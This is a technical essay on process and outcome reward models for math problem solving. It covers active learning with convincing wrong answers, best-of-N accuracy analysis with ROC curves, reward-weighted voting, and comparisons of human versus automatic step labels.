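Mistakes like this do the most damage in best-of-N. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified reward model that only accepts or rejects solutions, so that best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, the chance of picking a right one approaches

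$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. With 10% of solutions right, a model that accepts 5% of the wrong ones can't get above 69%, however many samples it sees. Cutting that 5% to 1% raises the ceiling to 92%. Rejecting right solutions is less serious. A model that accepts no wrong solutions can reject half of the right ones and still approach 100%, because a large sample will contain others.

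The contrast is less sharp when a model makes both kinds of error. If it accepts 5% of wrong solutions and also rejects half of the right ones, the ceiling falls from 69% to 53%. A real PRM also ranks solutions instead of just accepting or rejecting them, so the wrong solutions that matter most are those at the top of the ranking. OpenAI's method sends these solutions to the labellers.

### Ten rounds of labelling and retraining

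OpenAI used this method throughout phase 2, in ten rounds that it called generations. Each round went as follows:

1. The large generator writes $N$ solutions to each problem.
2. The automatic grader picks out those with a wrong final answer.
3. The current best PRM scores these and ranks them.
4. Labellers rate the steps of the top $K$.
5. OpenAI retrains the PRM on all the latest data, and the next round begins.

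Without retraining, the PRM would keep selecting solutions with the same kinds of mistake for labelling. Once it has learned to detect one kind, solutions containing that mistake rank lower and other solutions take their place.

Lightman and colleagues tried two versions of step 4, taking the top $K$ solutions either to each problem or across the whole dataset. The dataset-wide version concentrates on the problems where the PRM is most often fooled, but it could fill a round with near-copies of one mistake. The per-problem version covers every problem, including those where the PRM already catches every wrong answer. That may be how the wrong solution about 20! reached a labeller in one of the last rounds, although the PRM had scored it at only 0.011.

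Both versions also magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions to a problem are right and the grader wrongly rejects 1% of them, or six. Suppose also that 5% of the 400 wrong solutions, or 20, fool the PRM. The six misgraded solutions will probably score highly too, so they make up almost a quarter of the apparently convincing wrong answers. They don't corrupt the step labels, since the labeller can see that the steps are fine, but they use up labelling time on solutions the PRM had scored correctly.

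Lightman and colleagues tested active learning on small models, using PRM_large instead of people to label the solutions. The obvious test would have been to have people label a second, randomly chosen set of solutions and train another PRM on it, but they considered such tests too expensive.

### The test with PRM_selector

OpenAI first trained a small, weak reward model, PRM_selector, on one solution to each problem. It was used only to score 1,000 solutions per problem from the small generator, and those scores determined which solutions PRM_large would label.

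To build a training set with ten solutions per problem, for example, the team took the eight wrong-answer solutions that PRM_selector scored highest, then the two highest-scoring of the remaining 992, whether right or wrong. Training sets of other sizes had the same 80/20 split. PRM_large labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on those labels.

The 20% is meant to keep the data from being too biased towards wrong answers. Without it, nearly every solution in the training set would look convincing and contain a mistake, so the PRM could learn to predict a mistake regardless of the steps. On most problems, the highest-scoring solutions left over are probably correct, so the 20% also supplies examples of how a sound solution ends. In the human dataset, the correct solutions OpenAI added by hand would have helped in the same way.

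Training on the selected solutions produced better PRMs than training on the same number of random ones. Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so 10 selected solutions per problem should work about as well as 26 random ones.

### Where the factor of 2.6 comes from

Lightman and colleagues say they obtained the figure by comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, one with active learning and one without. This is a puzzling description, because the chart has a logarithmic data axis. Suppose accuracy with $n$ random solutions per problem is

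$$A_{\text{random}}(n) = a + b \log_{10} n.$$

If each selected solution is worth $c$ random ones, then

$$A_{\text{active}}(n) = A_{\text{random}}(cn) = a + b \log_{10} n + b \log_{10} c.$$

The two lines have the same slope, $b$, and the advantage appears as a horizontal shift of $\log_{10} c$, which is 0.41 for $c = 2.6$. A constant multiple therefore can't be read from a difference in slopes.

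If the slopes do differ, the multiple changes with the amount of data. Suppose, with invented figures, that both lines start at the same accuracy with one solution per problem, and that each tenfold increase in solutions raises accuracy by 8 points if they are random and 10 points if they are selected. With $n$ selected solutions per problem, each is then worth $n^{0.25}$ random ones, which is 1.8 when $n$ is 10 and 3.2 when $n$ is 100. The multiple would be 2.6 only when $n$ is about 46.

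The two lines on this chart were most likely roughly parallel, and the team probably got 2.6 by measuring the shift between them. The figure is unlikely to be the ratio of their slopes. If the lines started together and one were 2.6 times as steep, ten selected solutions would give the same accuracy as about 400 random ones. The ratio of slopes would equal the data multiple on a non-logarithmic axis, provided accuracy rose in a straight line there. The paper doesn't give the slopes or heights of the lines, specify which points went into the fit, or include a margin of error for the estimate.

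The margin of error on the 2.6 multiple could be wide, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in data, a multiple of 2.6 corresponds to a gap of about 4 points. If the true gap were one point (five problems out of 500) smaller or larger, the multiple would be 2.1 or 3.3.

The estimate also relies on extrapolation for the larger training sets. The random series stops at 200 solutions per problem, which 77 selected solutions should match if the multiple is right. No random training set is large enough to compare with selected sets of more than 77 solutions per problem.

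### The shortfall at 200 solutions

With 200 selected solutions per problem, the PRM did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is that 200 is a large share of the 1,000 solutions available, so the selected ones lack diversity.

The selection must also become less strict as the training set grows. The team needs only the eight most convincing wrong answers when it selects ten solutions per problem, but it needs 160 when it selects 200, and the last of these may not be convincing at all. On a problem with a pass rate above 84%, the pool contains fewer than 160 wrong answers. The advantage of active learning has to disappear eventually, because selecting all 1,000 solutions would be the same as labelling everything. A larger pool would postpone this, but it would require generating and scoring more solutions.

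A second, more awkward problem concerns the retraining that OpenAI relied on in the human rounds. In the main small-scale test, PRM_selector never changed. The team also tried retraining it between rounds on all the data labelled so far, but this was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. Lightman and colleagues still expect some form of retraining to help, though they acknowledge having no concrete evidence for it. The factor of 2.6 therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers once, with a fixed model, but doesn't show that ten rounds of retraining were better than one.

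### What the estimate leaves out

The 2.6 figure is measured in solutions, but labellers are paid for their time. A convincing wrong answer may take longer to label because its mistake is subtle, and if the mistake comes late, the labeller has to rate more steps to reach it. But random samples include more correct solutions, which the labeller must read to the end. The saving in hours could therefore be larger or smaller than the saving in solutions. The comparison of training data has the same uncertainty, since the selected solutions may have had more labelled steps each.

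If active learning also made the human labels 2.6 times as efficient, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would be as useful for training as about 195,000 random ones. The large outcome reward model (ORM) trained on roughly 1.2 million solutions, so active learning would have closed only part of the gap in training data.

The method also needs the correct final answer to every problem, which MATH provides. A proof or an essay has no final answer to check, so software can't pick out the wrong ones before someone is paid to read them.

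### Choosing solutions the PRM is unsure about

ActPRM, a later method described in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), needs no answer key because it selects solutions that the PRM is uncertain about. It gives the PRM about 32 separate output layers, or heads, which score each step independently. ActPRM selects a solution if the heads' scores for a step differ enough (a standard deviation above 0.005) or if their prediction for it is less than 95% confident. It checks only the steps up to the first one that the PRM predicts is wrong. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, then labels the selected solutions, and the PRM trains on those labels.

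In a test on a fixed pool of solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 score of 0.673 with half of the pool labelled, 3.3% better than random selection with the same number of labels. F1 here combines how well a PRM does on faulty solutions and on sound ones. The score rose to 0.680 with 62.5% of the pool labelled. ActPRM then filtered 1,061,763 solutions and kept 563,030, which reduced the number of labels needed by 47%. The PRM trained on these scored 75.0% on ProcessBench and 65.5% on PRMBench, another test of finding mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues list the same PRMBench score for an existing PRM from the Qwen team.

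These savings aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's factor of 2.6. ActPRM's scores measure how well a PRM finds mistakes, whereas OpenAI measured how many problems a PRM solved in best-of-500. The two rules also look for different solutions, as some invented cases show:

| Solution | OpenAI's 80/20 rule | ActPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, but every head gives every step 0.99 | Selects it | Skips it |
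| Wrong answer, with the faulty step at 0.60 | Selects it if few others score higher | Selects it |
| Right answer, with one sound step at 0.60 | Probably skips it | Selects it |
| Right answer by faulty reasoning, but every head gives every step 0.99 | May select it as part of the 20% | Skips it |
| Wrong answer, with an obvious mistake at 0.01 in the first step | Skips it | Skips it |

The first row is the case OpenAI cared about most. ActPRM can't detect a mistake that all its heads confidently score as correct, and this could happen often because the heads share the same underlying model. The low threshold for disagreement helps somewhat, since a step with an average score of 0.97 still counts as uncertain if the heads differ by about a percentage point. OpenAI's rule catches confident mistakes because the answer key provides evidence from outside the PRM, but it misses mistakes in solutions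 that reach the right answer by luck.

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, combine the two ideas. They sample 32 solutions to each problem from each of three models, then keep the six wrong and two right solutions with the highest generator uncertainty. This mixture of 75% wrong and 25% right is close to OpenAI's, and selecting it also requires known answers. But the generator's uncertainty can be high on a step that the PRM judges easily, so this rule doesn't target the PRM's weaknesses.

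*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that mixing sound and faulty steps is useful. The study used 565,096 solutions to problems with images, in which fewer than 4% of the steps were labelled wrong. PRMs trained on a quarter of the data that favoured solutions with both right and wrong steps did better than PRMs trained on a random quarter. They also did better than PRMs trained on a quarter chosen for low success rates, where many of the "correct" labels were dubious. With a refined version of the rule, training on a tenth of the data matched training on the full set. A convincing wrong answer usually contains both right and wrong steps, since it starts well and then goes wrong. However, Li and colleagues chose their solutions after labelling, so their rule reduces training time but not the number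 of labels needed.

Active selection may not beat random selection in other settings. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two for training language models on preferences between answers, with equal labelling budgets. Its active method selects first by uncertainty and then by the difference in reward between the answers. As the title indicates, random selection was a strong competitor. This may be because samples from a capable model are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule has less to add.

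### Producing mistakes instead of waiting for them

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapt OpenAI's idea to automatic labelling, and credit convincing wrong answers as the inspiration for their own rule. Their system, OmegaPRM, uses Monte Carlo labelling and favours attempts that fail from a point where most others succeed. It then finds the first mistake by binary search. If seven of eight attempts from the same point reach the right answer, the eighth probably contains an avoidable slip, so OmegaPRM gives it priority. This finds mistakes the generator should have avoided, but the PRM might already recognise them.

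Agrawal and colleagues create more hard examples without new human labels. They take about 26,000 pairs of a good and a bad next step from PRM800K, then copy later steps of a solution to earlier points to make more bad steps, bringing the total to about 220,000 pairs. Their full training method cut the share of faulty steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. But a step copied to an earlier point may still be true, so the PRM learns to score whether a step belongs at that point as well as whether it is correct.

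*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) goes further by training a generator to fool the PRM. The generator rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution and earns a reward if the new step is wrong but the PRM accepts it. Meanwhile, the PRM trains to catch these steps. Half of its training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still catch older mistakes. Keeping a fixed share of correct steps might also have steadied OpenAI's retraining, though nobody has tested this on PRM_selector.

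Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM across several mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, however, their PRM tied with the strongest competitor with one of four generators and scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower with the other three. One weakness of the method is that a program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution, whereas OpenAI's labellers could recognise a correct step that took a different route.

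## Why the gap widens as more solutions are sampled

In the large comparison, the PRM's lead over both the ORM and majority voting grew with the number of candidate solutions, N. Lightman and colleagues take this to mean that the PRM is better at searching through a large number of solutions. But some widening was inevitable. When N is 1, every method submits the same solution and scores the generator's average pass rate. The PRM finishes 5.8 percentage points above the ORM, so the gap had to grow from zero, as it would for any reward model that ends up ahead of another.

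The behaviour at large N is more informative. The gap might keep growing, or it might stop once the accuracy of both reward models has settled. The weaker model's accuracy might level off or fall as the number of candidates increases.

Majority voting must level off because, with enough samples, it settles on the generator's most common answer. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, stayed near 43% on 128 MATH problems, although the samples included a correct solution to 98% of them. Once voting levels off, the PRM's lead over it widens for as long as the PRM keeps improving. This does not fully explain the PRM's growing lead over the ORM, because a reward model's accuracy has no such fixed limit.

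### A worked example

Suppose the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, and two hypothetical reward models rate each solution high or low. Both rate half of the correct solutions high. The strict model also rates 1% of the wrong solutions high, and the lenient model 5%. Best-of-N picks at random from the high-rated solutions, or from all the solutions if none are rated high.

Let $p$ be the pass rate, $t$ the share of correct solutions that get a high mark, and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that do. The share of all solutions with a high mark is then $s = pt + (1-p)f$, and the accuracy of best-of-N is

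$$A_N = \big[1-(1-s)^N\big]\,\frac{pt}{s} \;+\; (1-s)^N\,\frac{p(1-t)}{1-s}.$$

The first term is the chance that at least one candidate has a high mark, times the share of high-marked solutions that are correct. The second term covers the case where no candidate has a high mark. The whole expression is a special case of a formula that Iyengar gives for any number of score levels.

| Candidates | Strict model | Lenient model | Gap in points |
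|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 27.8% | 27.2% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 46.6% | 43.3% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 58.2% | 8.4 |
| 30 | 90.0% | 70.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |
| No limit | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |

When few solutions are sampled, the main obstacle is getting a correct solution with a high mark at all. This is equally likely under both models, and neither has many chances to make a mistake. When many are sampled, at least one almost always gets a high mark, so the result depends on what share of the high marks go to correct solutions. Out of 1,000 solutions, the strict model gives high marks to 100 correct and 8 wrong ones, while the lenient model gives them to 100 correct and 40 wrong ones.

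On this one problem, the gap has stopped growing by 100 candidates. Across a whole benchmark it can grow for much longer, because hard problems need more candidates to reach that point. The generator solves the tan 100° problem only 0.1% of the time, so a set of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including a correct solution, and a set of 1,860 has an 84% chance. A strict reward model can therefore still be gaining on such hard problems after the gap on easier ones has stopped growing. So even a gap that was still growing near 1,860 candidates wouldn't show that either reward model behaves differently with that many candidates.

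### Why the highest scores matter most

Real reward models give many different scores, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes how well those scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones. For a given threshold, $F$ is the share of wrong solutions that score above it, and $T(F)$ is the share of correct solutions that do. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The part near the origin describes the highest-scoring solutions.

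Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that, for a given problem, best-of-N accuracy depends only on the pass rate and this curve:

$$A_N = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \big[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1}\,dF.$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong solution wins. If only a share $F$ of the other wrong solutions outscore a given wrong solution, the expression in square brackets is the probability that a random competitor scores lower than it does. The solution wins only if all $N-1$ competitors score lower.

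As N grows, the power $N-1$ shrinks the integrand to almost nothing except where $F$ is close to 0. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $k$, the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

The slope is the probability that a correct solution scores at the very top divided by the probability that a wrong one does. In the worked example, it is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the strict model and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for the lenient one, which gives the limits of 92.6% and 71.4%.

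With only two candidates, accuracy depends on the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. The accuracy is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\text{AUC}$. AUC is a common measure of ranking quality, and the two models are almost equal on it, with 0.745 for the strict model and 0.725 for the lenient one. Yet their accuracies end up 21 points apart as more solutions are sampled.

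Results at small N can't guarantee anything about large N. Dorner and colleagues show that if a reward model's accuracy levels off below 100%, it is possible to construct two other models that match it as closely as desired up to any chosen N, after which the accuracy of one approaches 100% and that of the other approaches 0%. For example, suppose the lenient model gives a special mark, above the high mark, to one wrong solution in 10,000 and to no correct ones. This lowers accuracy by about half a point with 100 candidates and ten points with 1,860. As the number of candidates grows further, one of these solutions becomes almost certain to turn up, and accuracy approaches zero.

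The same paper reports milder cases with real models. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged solutions to the GSM8K test problems, they were equally accurate with few candidates and differed only with more. In practice, though, average ranking quality is a better guide than the worst case suggests. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with up to 32 candidates per problem, to predict where fewer candidates would give better results. A measure based only on the highest scores predicted this very well, but the ordinary accuracy of the reward model's rankings did about as well.

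OpenAI's comparison selects solutions from much higher in the ranking than those tests do. The chance that all N candidates fall below a given percentile $u$ of the scores is $u^N$. The winner therefore comes from the top 1% about half the time with 64 candidates, and from the top 0.04% about half the time with 1,860.

OpenAI trained the PRM on solutions near the top of its ranking by labelling convincing wrong answers. It trained the ORM on random solutions, few of which would have been near the top of the ORM's ranking. Some of the widening in the large comparison may therefore come from the choice of training solutions rather than the step labels. That choice can't explain all of it, because the small PRM also outperformed the small ORMs after training on exactly the same random solutions.

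### Easy and hard problems

Lightman and colleagues divided the 500 test problems into fifths by the generator's pass rate and plotted both reward models' accuracy on each fifth. The PRM was more accurate on all five. Sampling more candidates helped most on the hardest problems, as one would expect if correct solutions to them are rare. On the easiest problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate as more candidates were sampled, while the PRM's accuracy held steady.

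The two invented reward models would not produce this pattern. If their slopes stayed at 50 and 10 on every problem, their accuracy with unlimited candidates would depend on the pass rate as follows:

| Pass rate | Strict model | Lenient model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.6% | 9.2% | 24.4 |
| 5% | 72.5% | 34.5% | 38.0 |
| 20% | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 90.9% | 7.1 |
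| 95% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |

A reward model that gives high scores to too many wrong solutions still does well on easy problems, because few of the solutions are wrong. That flaw alone can't explain why the ORM lost accuracy on some of the easiest problems. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy on a problem can't fall as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that solutions with higher scores are always at least as likely to be right. So on those problems, the ORM must have had a band of very high scores in which solutions were wrong more often than those scored just below.

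Lightman and colleagues describe these flawed solutions as adversarial examples that fool the ORM, though nobody designed them to. If one in a thousand samples is a flawed solution that the ORM scores above every sound one, a set of ten samples will rarely include such a solution, but a set of 1,860 probably will.

The automatic grader seems unlikely to explain the widening gap. It rejects some correct answers because of their format, so a reward model that ranked one of them first would be marked wrong. But the ORM was trained on that kind of grading, so if anything it should have learned to avoid formats that the grader rejects. The PRM was less likely to learn this, yet its accuracy didn't fall as more solutions were sampled.

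The slip is small, however. Each fifth contains 100 problems, so one percentage point is one problem. Lightman and colleagues show the breakdown only as curves and don't report how many problems the ORM lost. The slip is good evidence that the ORM has this weakness, but weaker evidence that the weakness accounts for much of the 5.8-point gap. Most of the gap must come from problems on which the ORM gained less than the PRM, rather than those on which it got worse.

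### Earlier and later cases of falling accuracy

OpenAI had already seen a reward model lose accuracy at large N. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter ORM choose from varying numbers of solutions to each GSM8K problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then declined. They gave the same explanation for the decline, that sampling more solutions raises the risk of finding ones that fool the model. They usually sampled 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

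They also had reason to think such models could be fooled. A small ORM judged a much larger model's solutions remarkably well, which suggested to them that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the argument thoroughly. A heuristic can sort ordinary solutions well and still give the highest score to an unusual wrong one.

Gui and colleagues work out when accuracy should rise, level off or fall. They treat a score as the solution's true value plus a random error. For solutions that are simply right or wrong, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur:

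| Errors in the scores | Slope $k$ at the origin | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Infinite | Approaches 100% |
| Laplace distribution (large errors more common) | Finite, above 1 | Levels off below 100% |
| Heavy-tailed distribution (huge errors fairly common) | 1 | Rises, then returns to the pass rate |
| Normal, but with more variation among wrong solutions | 0 | Eventually approaches 0% |

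With normal errors, a score far above the usual range is much more likely if the solution is right, because a wrong solution would need an even larger error to reach it. With heavy-tailed errors, needing a larger error hardly changes the likelihood, so an extreme score gives almost no information about whether the solution is right. If the scores of wrong solutions are more spread out, wrong solutions produce the most extreme scores. The invented reward models, whose accuracy levels off, behave as if their errors followed a Laplace distribution.

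OpenAI's models score solutions from 0 to 1, so their errors can't have long tails on that scale. This doesn't matter here because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching the scale, for instance by converting probabilities to log-odds, leaves the same solution ranked first.

Gui and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics seldom fell as the number of candidate solutions grew. They sampled 256 solutions to each MATH-500 and GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four outcome-level reward models. When a reward model was given both the question and the solution, accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline. It did when one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the solutions to the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy then peaked at four candidates and was six points lower at 256. Removing the question also changed the input format, which may have contributed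 to the decline, since replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual format produced no clear decline.

In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the highest-scoring answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Reward models for mathematics usually level off and seldom decline much, which is consistent with the ORM's slight decline on the easiest MATH problems. But Gui and colleagues did not test PRMs, and they also prove that no finite set of samples can rule out a decline at larger sample sizes, so OpenAI's results with 1,860 solutions per problem can't show how well the PRM would choose among 20,000.

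### Voting instead of trusting the highest score

Reward-weighted voting is less exposed than best-of-N to a single overrated solution, because it adds up the scores of all solutions that reach each final answer. With many candidates, an answer's total is roughly N times the share of candidates that reach it, $q_a$, times their average score, $\bar r_a$. The rule then picks the answer with the largest $q_a\,\bar r_a$, so a few extreme scores have little effect on the choice.

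This could remove the gap in the worked example. Let the high mark be worth 1 and the low mark 0. The right answer's share of the total is 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10. Under the lenient model, the wrong solutions contribute at most 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04, even if they all give the same answer. With enough candidates, both reward models would choose the right answer every time, instead of 92.6% and 71.4% of the time.

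However, the values of the scores now matter as well as their order. If the low mark is worth 0.5, any wrong answer shared by 30% of the candidates gets a higher total than the right answer under either model. Voting also makes it hard to choose a rare answer. On the tan 100° problem, about one candidate in a thousand is correct. If a fifth of the candidates agreed on some wrong answer, the correct ones would need an average score 200 times as high to win the vote. Best-of-N selects the right answer as long as one correct solution scores highest.

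Lightman and colleagues don't say why reward-weighted voting made no noticeable difference for the PRM. Perhaps the PRM seldom gave its highest score to a wrong solution that voting could have overruled, or perhaps voting corrected the answers to some problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on others, where few samples were right. They report no results for reward-weighted voting with the ORM, which would matter more because the ORM had more mistakes for voting to correct.

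The omission also affects the comparison with DeepMind's earlier near-tie, since Uesato and colleagues chose solutions by reward-weighted voting in that study. But the choice of rule probably explains only a little of the difference in results, because they found that reward-weighted voting lowered the share of wrong final answers by about one percentage point compared with taking the highest-scoring solution.

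Voting has helped other reward models more. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions with right final answers above those with wrong ones, so it is a kind of ORM. It then chose among 32 solutions from a much larger model on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

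| Problems | One solution | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Reward-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

On all three mathematics sets, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions (best-of-32) did worse than a plain vote, but weighting the votes by the same scores did better. The scores evidently contained useful information, but the highest score alone was not reliable enough to pick the answer. Switching from best-of-32 to reward-weighted voting gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025, more than the PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH.

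*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports a similar result for PRMs that derive their step scores from outcome labels. Two versions did not beat majority voting when used alone to select solutions, but did when their scores were used to weight the votes.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found another compromise, a plain vote among only the highest-scoring solutions. With 100 solutions, voting among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, voting among roughly the top 30 did. This way, a rare answer can win if the reward model ranks it highly, but a single overrated solution can't decide the result.

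Voting would therefore probably have improved the scores of OpenAI's ORM, though it is hard to guess by how much. On MATH, the ORM scored 2.8 points above majority voting, unlike the reward model in the table. On the AP exams it scored below majority voting, so voting could have helped more there.

### What the released solutions could settle

OpenAI released the scored solutions with a program that computes best-of-N results, so anyone can test these explanations without training a model or sampling new solutions.

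The first step is to compute accuracy at every N without the noise of drawing random subsets. Suppose a problem has $M$ solutions, ranked so that rank 1 has the highest score. In a random set of N of them, the solution at rank $i$ wins if the set includes it and the other $N-1$ members all come from the $M-i$ solutions below it. The probability of this is

$$w_i = \binom{M-i}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

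Adding up $w_i$ over the correct solutions gives the expected accuracy on that problem, and averaging over the problems gives the exact curve. If several solutions tie in score, each gets the average of their weights. Gui and colleagues use the same formula but count the ranks from the bottom.

The scores for the four solutions to the marble problem rank A first, then B, C and D, and only A is correct. Two of the four can be drawn in six ways. A is in three of those pairs and has the higher score in each, so best-of-2 is right 50% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for one candidate, 75% for three and 100% for four.

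With 1,860 solutions, the formula also shows that the right-hand end of each curve rests on little evidence. At N = 1,000, the highest-scoring solution is selected 54% of the time, the second 25% and the third 11%, so three solutions to each problem account for 90% of the result. Random subsets of this size overlap heavily, and the selected solution is nearly always one of the same few. The narrow bands they produce around a curve are therefore a poor guide to what a fresh set of 1,860 solutions would give.

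OpenAI discarded unfinished solutions, so some problems have fewer than 1,860. Ranking the discarded solutions last and counting them as wrong would keep $M$ the same for every problem and make the value at N = 1 a true pass rate.

Four calculations would be especially useful:

1. **The gap at large N.** Compare the PRM's lead at, say, 400 and 1,860 candidates, with error bars from resampling the problems and not only the solutions. This would show whether the gap was still growing and how sure one can be.
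2. **The ORM with voting.** Apply reward-weighted voting, and a vote among the highest-scoring solutions, to both reward models at every N. Any setting, such as how many solutions may vote, should come from one half of the problems and be tested on the other half.
3. **The top of each ranking.** For each problem, compare the share of correct solutions among the top 1, 10 and 100 with the pass rate. This would show whether the ORM is too lenient in general or makes a few severe mistakes.
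4. **The ORM's losses on easy problems.** Find the problems on which its accuracy falls and read the solutions it ranks first. Some may be correct answers that the grader rejected.

The second calculation matters most for explaining the gap. If voting brought the ORM close to the PRM's 78.2%, most of the gap would come from a few overrated solutions at the top of the ORM's ranking, and a developer could close the gap without paying for step labels. If the ORM stayed near 72%, its scores would lack information that the PRM's scores contain, and a different selection rule couldn't supply it. OpenAI released the data in 2023, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

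## Whether the advantage holds with other generators, other labels and in training

*Math-Shepherd*, from December 2023, was an early test of whether a PRM would still beat an ORM without GPT-4 and without human labels. Its results allow a comparison of voting and best-of-N for both kinds of reward model, though on other models' solutions.

### Automatic labels on open models' solutions

Math-Shepherd replaced the labellers with Monte Carlo labelling, using hard labels from eight attempts per step by Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. This produced step labels for about 270,000 solutions to MATH training problems. An ORM learned from the final answers of the same solutions. Each reward model then chose from 256 candidates for each of OpenAI's 500 test problems, with the PRM's lowest step score as the solution score. These are the percentages solved:

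| Method | LLaMA2-70B | Llemma-34B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 39.4 | 44.2 | 45.4 |
| ORM, best-of-256 | 40.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| PRM, best-of-256 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| ORM, reward-weighted voting | 42.0 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| PRM, reward-weighted voting | 45.2 | 47.3 | 48.1 |

The PRM led the ORM by 4.1, 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points with best-of-256, and by 3.2, 1.9 and 1.1 points with reward-weighted voting. Because most of the lead remained under voting, a few overrated solutions at the top of the ORM's ranking explain only a small part of its deficit with these models. The smallest lead, about six problems, could be chance, but the PRM came first with every generator and both selection methods. As in OpenAI's results, its lead grew with the number of candidates, which ranged here from 1 to 256 solutions generated by LLaMA2-70B.

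Human judgement can't explain this lead, because every label comes from checking final answers. The step labels do include the results of eight more attempts from each step, which the ORM wasn't trained on. Producing those results takes computation instead of labellers' time.

The size of the reward model also mattered. As the number of candidate solutions grew, accuracy rose with 70-billion-parameter reward models but tended to fall with 7-billion-parameter ones. When a small reward model chose among a large generator's solutions, its choices were less accurate than a majority vote. OpenAI avoided this problem by building its large reward models from the same base model as the generator.

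### PRM800K on other models' solutions

PRM800K's human labels did worse than the automatic ones in *Math-Shepherd*. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to its dataset being about four times the size of PRM800K, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than the open models being tested. A PRM that has learned to recognise GPT-4's mistakes may miss another model's.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, suspected the same mismatch. They trained a PRM on PRM800K to judge solutions by Google's PaLM 2, and found that even best-of-N, which simply takes the top-scoring sample, often picked a wrong solution that the PRM had overrated. They give no figures for this failure. When they switched to Monte Carlo labels on PaLM 2's own solutions, their PRM consistently beat an ORM, by a margin that grew with the number of samples.

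Yet the PRM800K labels worked well in a later test with generators unrelated to GPT-4. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, trained PRMs with 1.5 billion parameters on different datasets and used them for a weighted best-of-128 on the 500 MATH problems. With Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as the generator, the PRM trained on PRM800K solved 56.2%, compared with 51.6% for majority voting and 48.8% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. With Google's Gemma2-2B, the PRM trained on PRM800K solved 35.8%, compared with 17.6% for majority voting and 34.6% for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

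These results may differ because of how closely the labelled solutions matched the generator's. In the two studies where automatic labels did better, the labelled solutions came from the generator itself or from closely related models. Human labels did better with Phi-3 and Gemma, which neither dataset matched. Matching the generator may therefore matter more than who does the labelling, and human labels may be the better choice when neither dataset matches. Label quality also matters, since Sun, Du and colleagues got 57.2% on Phi-3 and 38.0% on Gemma2-2B with just 50,000 carefully filtered automatic labels, none of them on those models' solutions.

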